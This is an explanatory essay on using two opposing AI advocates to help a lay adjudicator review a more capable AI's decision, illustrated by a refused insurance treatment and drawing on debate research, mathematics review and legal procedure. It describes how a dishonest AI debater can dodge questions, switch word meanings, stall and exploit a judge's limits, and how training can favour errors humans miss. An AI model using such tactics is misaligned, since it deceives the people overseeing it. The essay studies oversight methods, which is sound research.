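# Human Appeals Argued by Opposing AI Advocates: Can Non-Experts Overturn the Wrong Decisions of More Capable Systems?

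## Why a decision can be too difficult for its reviewer

An appeal is a request for someone other than the original decision-maker to review a decision and change it if it was wrong. Courts, insurers, universities and tax offices all hear appeals. An appeal gives the losing party a hearing, which people may value even when they lose again, and it gives the first decision-maker a motive to have decent reasons. Its main purpose is to correct mistakes, which a reviewer can only do if she can tell a wrong decision from a right one. Institutions usually try to ensure this by choosing reviewers who are at least as good at judging the question as the first decision-maker, such as a senior official or a larger panel of judges.

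That arrangement fails once an AI system makes better decisions than the people who would review it. One proposed replacement still leaves the ruling to a human, who picks the winner of an argument between two AI systems, one defending the contested decision and one opposing it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the underlying method, which closely resembles a trial with opposing lawyers, as a way to train AI systems.

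### A refused treatment

In a hypothetical case, a health insurer uses an AI system to decide which expensive treatments to cover. A doctor requests one of these treatments for a patient. The system processes the patient's file, about nine hundred pages of clinic letters, scan reports, blood results and prescriptions, and compares it with published evidence on similar patients. It denies the request on the grounds that the treatment is unlikely to help this patient. The patient appeals.

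The adjudicator, who hears the appeal, is fair and careful, but she has one afternoon for the case and no medical training. Suppose also that, in audits of past cases, the system was right more often than the insurer's own doctors and much more often than any layperson.

On her own, the adjudicator can start reading the nine hundred pages, but she does not know which of them matter. If she asks the system for its reasons, she will get several fluent paragraphs. If they contain a mistake, it is probably somewhere only a specialist would look, and perhaps not every specialist would.

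### When the reviewer is the weaker judge

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a human can contribute to them. People can do some tasks themselves, such as saying what an image shows, and a system can learn these by imitation. They cannot do other tasks, such as controlling a robot so that it does a backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In a third group of tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find, even with an explanation. Ordinary review works when the reviewer could have made the decision herself or can see on inspection whether it is good, but the refused treatment is harder to judge than that.

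The reviewer's trouble goes beyond being unable to redo the reasoning. Her disagreement with the system also loses most of its value as a warning sign. Suppose each case has exactly one right answer, authorise or refuse. The cases the system gets right are those that both it and the reviewer get right, plus those that it alone gets right. The same holds for the reviewer. Subtract one total from the other and the shared cases cancel:

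share where only the system is right − share where only the reviewer is right = system's accuracy − reviewer's accuracy

If a system is more accurate overall than its reviewer, it is right in more than half of their disagreements, however their errors overlap. For example, if the system is right in 95 cases out of 100, the reviewer is right in 80, and their errors are independent, they disagree in 23 cases out of 100. The reviewer is wrong in 19 of those 23.

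This is true on average, but appeals are not an average sample of decisions. Patients appeal only refusals, and they may appeal more often when they know something that isn't in the file. A patient who tells the adjudicator that the pharmacy record belongs to somebody else has given her a good reason to distrust the system in this case, however accurate it is in general. Without such a reason, she has only a feeling that the refusal looks wrong, which the arithmetic discounts. If she understands her position, she will then uphold every decision that comes before her, and each appeal will take an afternoon without correcting anything.

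There is also reason to expect the system's mistakes to be ones that people miss. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* about AI systems that do alignment research, which studies how to make AI behave as people intend. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to human judges, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones the judges are least likely to catch. AI systems also make errors unlike human ones, which reviewers tend not to look for. Their example is a system that names a test file in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Finally, some arguments may be beyond what people can follow.

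The point about human approval applies only partly to medical refusals. An insurer could train its system on what later happened to patients instead of on what reviewers liked, which would reduce the pressure to make decisions that look right. But the adjudicator reads the system's written reasons, and somebody probably did train the system to write reasons that people find convincing. Bowkis and colleagues add that most fields survive errors that go undetected at first because later experience exposes them. That is harder with a refusal, because if the patient never receives the treatment, nobody observes what it would have done.

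*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, names five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. Three of them describe the adjudicator's situation fairly well: limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and "expertise-limited verification", meaning that people can only check what they know enough to check. The other two, biased judgement and contested values, would be a problem for her even with a short file and an easy question.

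### The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

Experts have struggled with review even in mathematics, which ought to be the easiest field in which to review a more capable system. Mathematicians agree on what a proof is, and Bowkis and colleagues use proving a result as an example of a task with clear criteria for success.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, mostly the work of an unreleased AI model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. Many of the papers run to over 100 pages, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that mathematicians will need years to work out what is in them.

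These papers are not obviously bad. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had produced the result on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would get an instant Fields Medal, as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports. But a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one of them and the other two had built on it. The company revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Accounts differ on who found the sign error, which matters for judging how well outside review worked. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* credits OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)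 credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, but nobody can yet say which proofs those are.

The reviewers in this case are specialists reading work in their own fields. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even going through the abstracts overwhelming. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker OpenAI model, about the release, and its answer described at least one of the high-profile results as a serious hallucination. That answer alone isn't enough to tell whether the result is wrong or the weaker model failed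 to recognise that the stronger system was right.

Mathematicians have a tool that the adjudicator lacks, a programming language called Lean in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The need for such a tool predates AI. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts that referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, but could not certify all of it, so Hales turned to computer checking. About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release come with a Lean version, leaving readers as the only check on the rest.

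Lean reduces the human's work but doesn't eliminate it. A person must still confirm that the statement the computer checked is the one the mathematicians cared about. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math*, four days after the release, that nobody had yet confirmed this for the collection. They saw little room for a mismatch in the Riemann result, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses standard definitions. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge did find a mismatch in OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The team showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the accompanying paper, so the computer had not checked the proof that the paper's readers were studying. Hansen thinks the code does contain a real solution, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have found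 two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

It is far better to give a human nine lines to review than the 199-page Riemann manuscript. But medicine has no equivalent of Lean, so nobody can write "this treatment is unlikely to help this patient" in a formal language and have a computer certify it from the file. In medicine, a question small enough for the adjudicator to judge has to come from another source.

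### Two advocates and a ruling

The proposal is to have two AI systems, called advocates, argue the case before the adjudicator. Both receive the whole file. The defender argues that the refusal was right, and the challenger argues that it was wrong. Each tries to win, and they answer each other in turn under rules that limit how much they may write. The adjudicator then upholds or overturns the refusal. Debate is the general name for a procedure in which AI systems with opposed goals argue before a judge who picks the winner.

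In the patient's case, the challenger might claim that the system counted an earlier drug as a failure when the patient had hardly taken it, and show the adjudicator a letter on page 412 as evidence that the clinic stopped the drug after nine days because of a shortage. The defender might reply that this makes no difference, because a second course, on page 655, lasted four months and had no effect. The challenger might then answer that the second course was at half the usual dose. The adjudicator would now have to decide whether a prescription was for the full dose, which she can look up, instead of whether the treatment would help, which she could never have answered.

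Irving and colleagues illustrate the same narrowing with the board game Go. A novice cannot judge a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human. But a second copy of AlphaZero can reply to the move, and the two can keep playing until the game ends. The novice then only has to see who has the higher score. The approach depends on their claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, though they write that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

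The Go example makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because a game of Go ends in a score that nobody disputes. An argument about a medical file may well end with two positions that both still sound reasonable. The adjudicator is then back to judging the medicine or, worse, how well each side writes. Irving and colleagues let the advocates show a judge small pieces of something too large to read, but they point out that this works only if the pieces cannot be false. The adjudicator therefore has to be able to open the file and check the pages the advocates cite. Arguing over the file also cannot supply a decisive fact that the file doesn't contain.

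### Debate as training and debate as appeal

Irving and colleagues designed debate as a method for training AI systems, which differs from using it to hear appeals. In their scheme, AI systems debate many questions during training, and the judge's verdicts serve as the reward. If honest answers tend to win, the systems learn to give honest answers, and can then answer questions without a debate. People don't have to judge most of the training debates either, because a model that has learned to predict human verdicts can replace them. An insurer that used debate in this way would train its system on thousands of arguments over old files, then decide the case of the patient with the nine hundred pages without a debate.

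An appeal takes place after the decision and produces a binding ruling for one patient, so it needs a different standard of accuracy from training. Training can tolerate a fair number of bad verdicts if they are random, because what matters is which behaviour wins over the long run. The main danger in training is consistent mistakes, which the systems will learn to exploit. In an appeal, a random bad verdict harms the patient as much as a consistent one.

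Another difference is that in the training game, each system chooses which answer to argue for, and both may choose the same one. An appeal assigns the advocates opposing sides, so one must attack the refusal even if it was plainly right. In every appeal with a right answer, a capable system therefore argues as well as it can for the wrong one.

The two uses of debate, in training and in appeals, can go together, since the advocates in an appeal need some kind of training and debate is an obvious candidate. But evidence that debate works for one use doesn't show that it works for the other. Even if debate makes trained models more truthful, a layperson may still be unable to rule correctly on a single file. And a system trained on laypeople's verdicts might not become honest even if they rule well, because training is a far more intensive search for the judges' weak spots than any one debate.

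### What "reliably overturn" demands

An adjudicator can make two kinds of mistake. One is a wrongful reversal, in which she overturns a correct refusal. The insurer then pays for a treatment that will not help, and the patient goes through its side effects. The other is a missed error, in which she upholds a wrong refusal and the patient goes without a treatment that would have worked.

An adjudicator can avoid missing any errors by overturning every decision, or avoid wrongful reversals by upholding every decision, without listening to the advocates. Avoiding both failures requires rulings that depend on whether the decision was actually wrong. So knowing that a procedure catches, say, four in five wrong decisions is of little use without also knowing the share of right decisions it overturns.

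The adjudicator's ruling also has to depend strongly enough on whether the system's decision was right, because the natural comparison is with letting every decision stand. A system that is better than its reviewers makes few mistakes, so wrongly reversing even a modest share of its right decisions can cancel the benefit of correcting the wrong ones. The adjudicator's task therefore gets harder as the system improves, because errors become rarer and those that remain are likely to be the ones that were difficult to see in the first place.

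## How two AI advocates argue before a human adjudicator

The adjudicator can tell wrong refusals from right ones only if the argument tends to favour the advocate who is right. Irving and colleagues tried to produce that tendency with a zero-sum game. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human then picks the winner, and might be told to choose whichever system said the most useful true thing.

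The outcome of the game depends on how the systems play once both are good at it. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when neither player could do better by changing only its own. Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium of their game, both systems tell the truth as convincingly as they can and search for whatever the other has missed. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, a system that lies will lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, so it would do better by telling the truth.

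Lying in a debate might be harder than telling the truth because one lie tends to need others. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The honest player points to a spot and calls it the cat's green eye. The liar has to call it something else, such as a blade of grass, and the honest player can then ask why there is no green above or below it. In informal play they found it extremely difficult to lie, though every judge knows what a cat looks like. The argument applies better to some medical claims than to others. A false statement about a dose has to fit the prescription, the pharmacy record and the clinic letters, but there may be much less evidence to contradict a false statement about how a patient would respond to a treatment she has never had.

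### One path down the medical file

In the insurance case, the refusal rests on a tree of claims. The top claim is that the treatment is unlikely to help. Suppose it depends on two sub-claims: that this patient properly tried a similar drug and it did nothing, and that people with that history rarely respond to the new treatment. Each sub-claim depends on others, down to single entries in the file.

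The challenger disputes the first sub-claim, citing the half dose. The defender replies that half was the correct dose for this patient, because weak kidneys clear the drug slowly. The challenger answers that the kidneys had recovered before the course began. The advocates now disagree about whether one blood test result, on page 640, is above or below the limit printed in the drug's leaflet, so the adjudicator compares the two numbers and rules.

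The adjudicator has heard nothing about the scans or the published studies. Irving and colleagues justify this by arguing that a capable challenger would have attacked the weakest point it could find, so if that point holds, the rest of the tree probably holds too. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, writing out all the reasoning in steps that a human can judge may take more text than the AI can produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

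How reliably the adjudicator can judge the whole tree from one path depends on how good the challenger is. Elizabeth Barnes, who studied debate at OpenAI, said in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan that a transcript in which one side seems to win is evidence for that side only if the opponent raised all the relevant criticisms. The adjudicator can't tell from the transcript whether the opponent did.

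To keep debates short, Irving and colleagues also have an advocate lose for switching to a different line of argument. If one player recommends a holiday in Alaska, the other counters with Bali, and the first then switches to Hawaii, the first player loses because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska. This rule doesn't hurt perfect players, since they would open with their best argument. In an appeal, though, a challenger that picks the wrong page first could lose a good case. The defender has a similar problem because one flaw is enough to lose, so a correct refusal could be overturned if the defender includes a weak reason for it.

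The adjudicator's confidence is a poor guide to when the debate should stop. She might have felt sure of one answer after hearing about the half dose, then sure of the opposite after hearing about the kidneys. Irving and colleagues would let the debate continue until one side no longer believes another statement could change her mind.

Some knowledge does not break down into a path like this. Barnes's example is a rule of thumb that a model holds because it worked throughout training. An insurer's system may well refuse a treatment because of such a rule, learned from a very large number of earlier patients. To defend the rule step by step, the advocates would need to say how well it worked on each half of those cases, then on each quarter, and so on, and they are unlikely to have kept that information.

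### What a limited judge could settle in theory

Irving and colleagues support the idea of a single path with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human with a program that never errs but is limited to polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question.

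On its own, this judge can settle only the problems it can solve, a class called P. With one adviser, it can also settle problems whose answers come with a short proof it can check, a class called NP. An adviser can prove that a file contains a full-dose prescription by opening the right page, but no single page can prove that the file contains none. With two opposed advisers, one can claim that no such page exists, and the other can refute the claim by opening one if it does. If the second adviser is trying to win and can find any such page that exists, its failure to produce one shows that the file contains none.

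Each further exchange extends what the judge can settle. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, and both advocates argue perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof uses a known theorem that any such problem can be restated as asking who wins a game in which players alternate moves and the final position is easy to score.

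Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can manage this. Suppose an advocate states how many primes there are below 2³⁰, a little over a billion, and how many are in the lower half of that range. The judge subtracts to get the number for the upper half. If the total is false, the number for at least one half must also be false, and the opponent names that half. The advocate then splits that half in the same way. After thirty rounds a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. An advocate who lied about the total loses, and the judge has only had to subtract and run one test.

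Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. It assumes a judge who makes no mistakes and advocates with unlimited computing power. Real advocates may know that a long argument is wrong without being able to find the error, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. The prime example also works because two halves of a count add up exactly to the whole, whereas medicine has no agreed formula for combining the parts of a prognosis. Still, the result shows that a judge who can't find an answer, or check it alone, can still rule correctly.

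### Rules against evasion

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes work at OpenAI in late 2019 in which humans took the role of the AI debaters. The questions were short physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. When the debaters could write freely, the debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to change the subject.

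Barnes and colleagues therefore broke the argument into numbered pieces. In each round, a debater supports a position with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters. The opponent attaches objections. The debater must either concede each objection, making it part of the argument, or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the only subject of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the debate. The defender of the refusal therefore can't answer a point about the dose with a paragraph about the scans. It has to either concede that the patient took half the dose or deny it and risk losing the debate on that point.

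Short claims also made it easier for debaters to switch between two meanings of a word. In the ice puzzles, a debater said that "the iceberg" sank and displaced more water, so the water spilled over. The debater meant the ice alone when the opponent attacked the first step, but the ice together with its air when the opponent attacked the second. A defender could do the same with "the patient completed a full course". This is true if "full" refers to the four months, but it would show that the drug failed only if "full" referred to the dose, and in that sense it is false.

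Cross-examination deals with this by letting each debater question a copy of its opponent, saved at the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy of the defender doesn't know which step the challenger means to attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it says that "full" meant four months, the challenger attacks the inference, and if it says that it meant the dose, the challenger attacks the fact. The challenger can also ask the question several times and show the adjudicator any contradictions. In the theoretical model, cross-examination extends the reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

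Barnes and colleagues' rule works best when the two debaters are copies of one model, because each can then predict what the other will say under questioning. But a dishonest debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent while staying consistent with its own saved copies, even though all of them are the same model. Barnes and colleagues suspect that this game has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable. An insurer that hired its two advocates from different companies would avoid some of this problem, but the advocates could no longer predict each other's answers.

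Someone also has to choose which disputed point to argue in the next round. The judge would be guessing, since she does not know which alleged mistake is real. The debaters do know, but a dishonest one would steer towards a side issue that nobody can resolve and hope for a draw. In the interview with Filan, Barnes suggested that whoever chooses the point should lose a small part of their score. An honest debater can take this penalty several times and still benefit, because the choices lead to a real mistake and a win, while a dishonest debater finds no mistake and never recovers the lost points. The penalty deters an advocate only if training has made it care about its score. In a live appeal, unresolved cases stay refused, so a defender can gain from confusion and may accept the penalty.

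Medical arguments also combine many pieces of weak evidence, and an opponent can make each piece look worthless by showing that it is uncertain. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, apply a similar idea to the final score. Each debater loses points for the distance between its own answer and the judge's final belief, and gains points for the opponent's distance:

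first debater's score = |judge's belief − second answer| − |judge's belief − first answer|

Suppose the defender puts the chance that the treatment helps at 10%, the challenger puts it at 60%, and the adjudicator ends at 40%. The defender is off by 30 points and the challenger by 20, so the challenger wins by 10. If the challenger had said 95%, it would have been off by 55 and lost by 25. A simple win-or-lose verdict doesn't penalize exaggeration in this way, and Irving and colleagues expect a debater who is losing under it to gamble, possibly on something misleading. The score still depends on what the adjudicator believes, so a debater can gain by misleading her under either system.

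When debaters take turns, the order can matter as much as the content. The last speaker can make a bold claim that nobody has time to answer. The first speaker can divide up the problem in a misleading way, even while making only true claims within that division, and force the other side to react. Barnes and colleagues have both debaters write their positive cases at the same time, before either sees the other's. Irving and colleagues had also suggested simultaneous turns, but warned that they may make the game noisier or harder to learn.

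Even a little evidence that nobody can falsify helps a judge a great deal. In the photograph game, each player may reveal only one pixel to the judge. If a player lies about the colour of a spot, the opponent can reveal that spot and win, so an opponent who declines to do so has in effect admitted that the claim is true. Links from the advocates' statements to the pages of the medical file would work similarly, and the adjudicator would usually not need to open them. They would stop an advocate from inventing a test result, but not from quoting a real one that a later page corrects. The adjudicator would depend on the opposing advocate to supply that page.

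### Assigned sides or a critic who may agree

Irving and colleagues see an advantage in letting both systems choose their answers, because then neither is assigned to fool the judge. An insurer could copy this by replacing the challenger with a critic that reads the file and either attacks the refusal or reports that it was right. The critic's decision to attack would then give the adjudicator some evidence about the refusal before she heard any arguments. An assigned challenger attacks every refusal, so she can learn only from the arguments it makes.

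How informative a concession is depends on how the critic is rewarded for it. If both systems gain from agreeing, they can benefit by overlooking each other's mistakes, so Irving and colleagues keep the systems' interests opposed. Kovařík and Carey's scoring rule handles this fairly well because each side scores exactly zero when the two answers are identical. A critic will then prefer to agree if it expects the adjudicator to see through a bad attack, and to attack if it expects to fool her, so concessions are most informative when the adjudicator is already hard to fool.

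The patient, however, is worse off if the critic agrees too easily. A critic built from the same model as the deciding system may share its mistake, and then nobody argues against the refusal. An assigned challenger has to look for the best case against the refusal even if it would not otherwise have questioned it.

Assigning sides also makes the test stricter. In their experiments, Irving and colleagues have one player be honest and the other lie, because if the honest player beats every possible liar, a system free to choose would choose honesty. But in an appeal, the advocate for the right side may be dishonest. Barnes and colleagues tell judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, to accept whatever both debaters agree on, and to rule against anyone they catch lying. They accept that the assumption may be false, since they only need honesty to beat every dishonest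 strategy, and what happens when both sides lie matters little for that purpose. An adjudicator who followed the same instructions could reject a good appeal because the challenger exaggerated one point.

### When telling the truth wins

The rules don't settle whether an honest advocate wins, even if nobody cheats. Kovařík and Carey study this in a simple model called feature debate. The world is a long list of facts, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. The debaters know every fact, and at each turn one of them truthfully reveals a fact. The judge starts with correct probabilities and updates them perfectly on the facts she has seen, but she must decide after a fixed number of turns.

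If each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, the true answer wins. Either debater can reveal every relevant fact alone, so neither gains anything by defending a false answer. But if there is even one more relevant fact than each debater has turns, the judge's final answer can be as wrong as the model allows.

A question is especially hard when one side has much more to prove than the other. Suppose the insurer must pay if the patient meets ten conditions, and the patient meets all of them. Each advocate may show four facts, and the adjudicator initially gives each condition an independent 50% chance of holding. The challenger proves four conditions, and the defender shows four true but irrelevant facts. Six conditions remain open, so the adjudicator puts the chance that all ten hold at (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%, and wrongly upholds the refusal. If the two systems could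 choose their answers, as they can in the model, both would do best to answer 1.6%, so training on questions like this would reward them for giving the wrong answer.

The failure depends on a judge who learns only from the facts she sees. A shrewder adjudicator would notice that the defender never showed an unmet condition, even though a single one would have won the case. The model also doesn't let debaters make summary claims. In the game of Irving and colleagues, the challenger could say that the patient meets all ten conditions and ask the defender to name an exception, which settles the matter in one exchange if the defender knows the file. Kovařík and Carey themselves think such high-level claims, and the commitments they create, are probably critical for debate to succeed.

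In the model, debate can also work well before all the facts are revealed, provided they are independent pieces of evidence. Each fact then shifts the judge's log odds by a fixed amount. These shifts add up, so each side presents its strongest facts first. The remaining error is the difference between the combined effects of the facts each side had no time to present, which is small if those facts are weak or roughly balanced. The evidence in a medical file is only partly independent, since five letters may repeat one doctor's observation.

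Other questions let a dishonest debater stall. The defender might show a record of a dangerous allergy, which the challenger can answer only by using a turn to show the later test that ruled it out. If the defender does this on the last turn, the challenger can't answer at all. Kovařík and Carey propose checking for such problems by running the debate again with the speaking order reversed, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. If the order makes a large difference to the scores, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. An insurer could run this check on old files before hearing any appeals. But it would not catch the case of the ten conditions, where the adjudicator ends at 1.6% whoever speaks first.

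## Why courts use opposing advocates, and when it brings out the facts

Trials in England, the United States and other common-law countries are adversarial, which means the parties find and present the evidence while a judge or jury listens and rules. Courts in these countries therefore often have to interpret silences like the defender's in the example of the ten conditions. Under the inquisitorial procedure common in continental Europe, the judge does most of the investigating and questioning.

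Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* compares inquisitorial and adversarial criminal trials. The inquisitorial judge starts with a file that summarises what each witness knows. Each witness tells the story in his own words, then the judge questions him, and then the lawyers may add a few questions. In that system, a lawyer who coaches a witness comes close to committing a crime. In an adversarial trial, each side calls its own witnesses, often after going through their testimony in the lawyer's office, and the other side cross-examines them. The judge has no file, so she rarely knows enough to ask good questions, even when the rules allow her to ask them.

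Most real systems are less pure than this. *Cross-Examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2021) points out that the parties in civil disputes in continental Europe also have to supply the evidence, although they do little or no cross-examining. Habit matters too. German law has allowed cross-examination since 1877, but Damaska reported in 1975 that nobody used it in practice.

### The best case for each procedure

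A judge who leads the inquiry needs some theory of the case before she can ask sensible questions, and she will then tend to ask questions and believe answers that fit it. A judge who only listens can keep an open mind for longer, which Damaska counts as an advantage of adversarial procedure. The insurer's adjudicator would benefit in the same way from hearing both advocates before she forms a view. Damaska is less certain of another possible advantage, that a hostile questioner may be better at exposing a witness's faulty memory.

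The argument for an inquisitorial judge is that opposing advocates leave out or damage evidence. If both sides would rather not mention a fact, the court never hears it. A witness who prepares with a lawyer may fill gaps in his memory with what the lawyer seems to want, and later sincerely remember it that way. Cross-examination can make a reliable witness look doubtful as easily as it can expose an unreliable one. A judge who stays silent also can't ask the question that would clear things up for her.

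The economist Gordon Tullock also argued that adversarial trials waste effort, in a passage that Club Troppo's *Common law versus civil law* (2008) quotes. He supposed that each side supplies 45% of the resources in an American trial and the court supplies the other 10%. Because one side is wrong, 45% of the effort goes into misleading the court. That share would be much smaller if the court did nearly all the work itself. Tullock made up the percentages, and his argument ignores what the effort uncovers. But by this measure an appeal between AI advocates does worse than a trial, because the adjudicator contributes one afternoon and almost half of the total effort goes into defending the wrong answer.

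### When silence is an admission

Economists have tried to specify when interested parties will give a judge the facts. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, assume that the parties can withhold evidence but can't forge it. They find that a sufficiently shrewd judge who knows what evidence could exist and what the parties want may learn everything from a single party with no opponent.

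Suppose a company sues a customer for the price of a machine. An inspector has graded the machine from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely, and only the company has the certificate. The judge will award more for a higher grade. If she treated silence as an average grade of 3, a company with a 4 or a 5 would show its certificate. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so a company with a 3 would also show it. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a company with a 2 would show it too. Only a company with a 1 gains nothing by showing its certificate, so the judge can safely read silence as a 1.

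This depends on the judge knowing that the certificate exists. Suppose half of all companies never had an inspection and can't prove that they didn't. The silent companies now include the uninspected ones, whose machines average 3, and the inspected ones with a 1 or a 2. Their overall average is about 2.6, so the judge assumes that score for any company that stays silent. A company with a 1 therefore benefits from hiding it, while the uninspected companies are rated lower than they should be.

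The parties also have to think through the chain of reasoning, or at least behave as if they had. In an experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, participants could reveal information about themselves. The researchers made the reasoning easier for some participants by having them decide one after another, and for others by making disclosure cheap. Each change increased disclosure, but it took both together to get nearly everyone to disclose.

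Milgrom and Roberts find that if the judge is naive or doesn't know which facts matter, competition between the parties is not generally enough to bring out all the facts. It can be enough when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If the customer also has a copy of the certificate, he will show it when the grade is 1 or 2, and the company will show it when the grade is 4 or 5. A judge who guesses 3 whenever she sees no certificate will then always be right, without having to work out why the parties stayed silent.

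### What two advocates add to one investigator

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, argues that an investigating judge is worse than two partisans even when her information is as good as theirs on average. His reason is the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses if a point is not established.

In a simplified version, suppose the company and the customer are equally likely to be right. If the company is right, it can prove it 80% of the time. If the customer is right, he can prove it 20% of the time. An investigator finds the truth 50% of the time, the average of the two. She has to guess in the other half of cases and gets half of those wrong, so her error rate is 25%. A judge in an adversarial trial can rule against the company whenever neither side proves anything, since the company would probably have had proof if it were right.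 She is wrong only when the company is right but has no proof. The company is right in half of all cases and lacks proof in 20% of those, so her error rate is 10%.

The judge's error rate in this version depends only on the better-informed side. Better information for the customer reduces errors only once he knows more than the company. An earlier working paper, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1997), describes increasing returns to an interested party's information but not to the arbitrator's. But if both sides can prove a good case 50% of the time, the judge is wrong in 25% of cases, as often as the investigator. Two AI advocates with the same file and abilities are in that position, so they lose this particular advantage.

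People also may not reason as Shin's judge does. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that people deciding laboratory disputes did not when the decisive facts never came out. Those in the adversarial version were more inclined than those in the inquisitorial version to divide the money equally. An adjudicator who can only uphold or overturn a refusal doesn't have that option, and it is hard to say what she would do instead.

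A more practical question is how to get anyone to look for the evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) consider a court that can't see how hard people work and can base their pay only on its decision. Suppose that searching for evidence on one side of a case takes 100 units of effort and succeeds 30% of the time. If the court receives evidence for only one side, that side wins. If it receives evidence for both sides or neither, it leaves things as they are.

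An advocate who works hard wins when she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which happens 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of the time. A prize of about 476 for winning therefore pays her 100 on average, enough to cover her effort, so two advocates cost the court 200 on average.

Now suppose the court hires one investigator and pays him a prize whenever his evidence changes the outcome. Searching one side gives him a 30% chance of the prize. Searching both raises this only to 42%, because he isn't paid if he finds evidence for both sides and it cancels out. To make the second search worth its cost of 100, the prize has to be about 833. He collects it 42% of the time, so he costs the court 350 on average instead of 200. If he finds evidence for both sides, he also has a reason to hide the evidence for one of them.

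*Partisan Advocates* finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents even when the court can pay for evidence directly. AI systems don't need a fee, but a similar problem can arise in training. If a developer rewarded a neutral reviewing system whenever it persuaded a human to change a decision, the system would learn to find objections. Unlike an opposing advocate, it would have little reason to check whether those objections had good answers.

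Partisans still choose what the judge sees. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare an investigator who averages all the evidence with a court that relies on the most favourable item from each side. Suppose five honest estimates of a loss are 90, 95, 100, 105 and 200. Their average is 118, but a judge who sees only the 90 and the 200 and splits the difference gets 145. When evidence is spread evenly between firm limits, the extremes can locate the middle better than the average does, and Kobayashi and Froeb conclude that neither method is always better. A nine-hundred-page medical file gives an advocate plenty of odd entries to choose from. The opposing advocate can point out that an entry is odd, but must use part of its limited space to do so.

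### Laboratory comparisons

Few experiments have compared how well adversarial and inquisitorial procedures find facts. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) list four. The most useful of these for AI appeals is *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, by Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000), which tested how often each procedure revealed a hidden fact in a dispute over money. The inquisitorial procedure revealed it more often when only one party knew the fact, but the adversarial procedure did so more often when the other party had some clue to it, presumably because that party knew what to ask about.

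Both advocates in the insurance appeal have the whole file, which this experiment suggests is close to the best condition for adversarial procedure. But if the patient never took the pills the pharmacy dispensed and nobody recorded that, neither advocate has a clue to follow, and the adjudicator would probably learn more by asking the patient.

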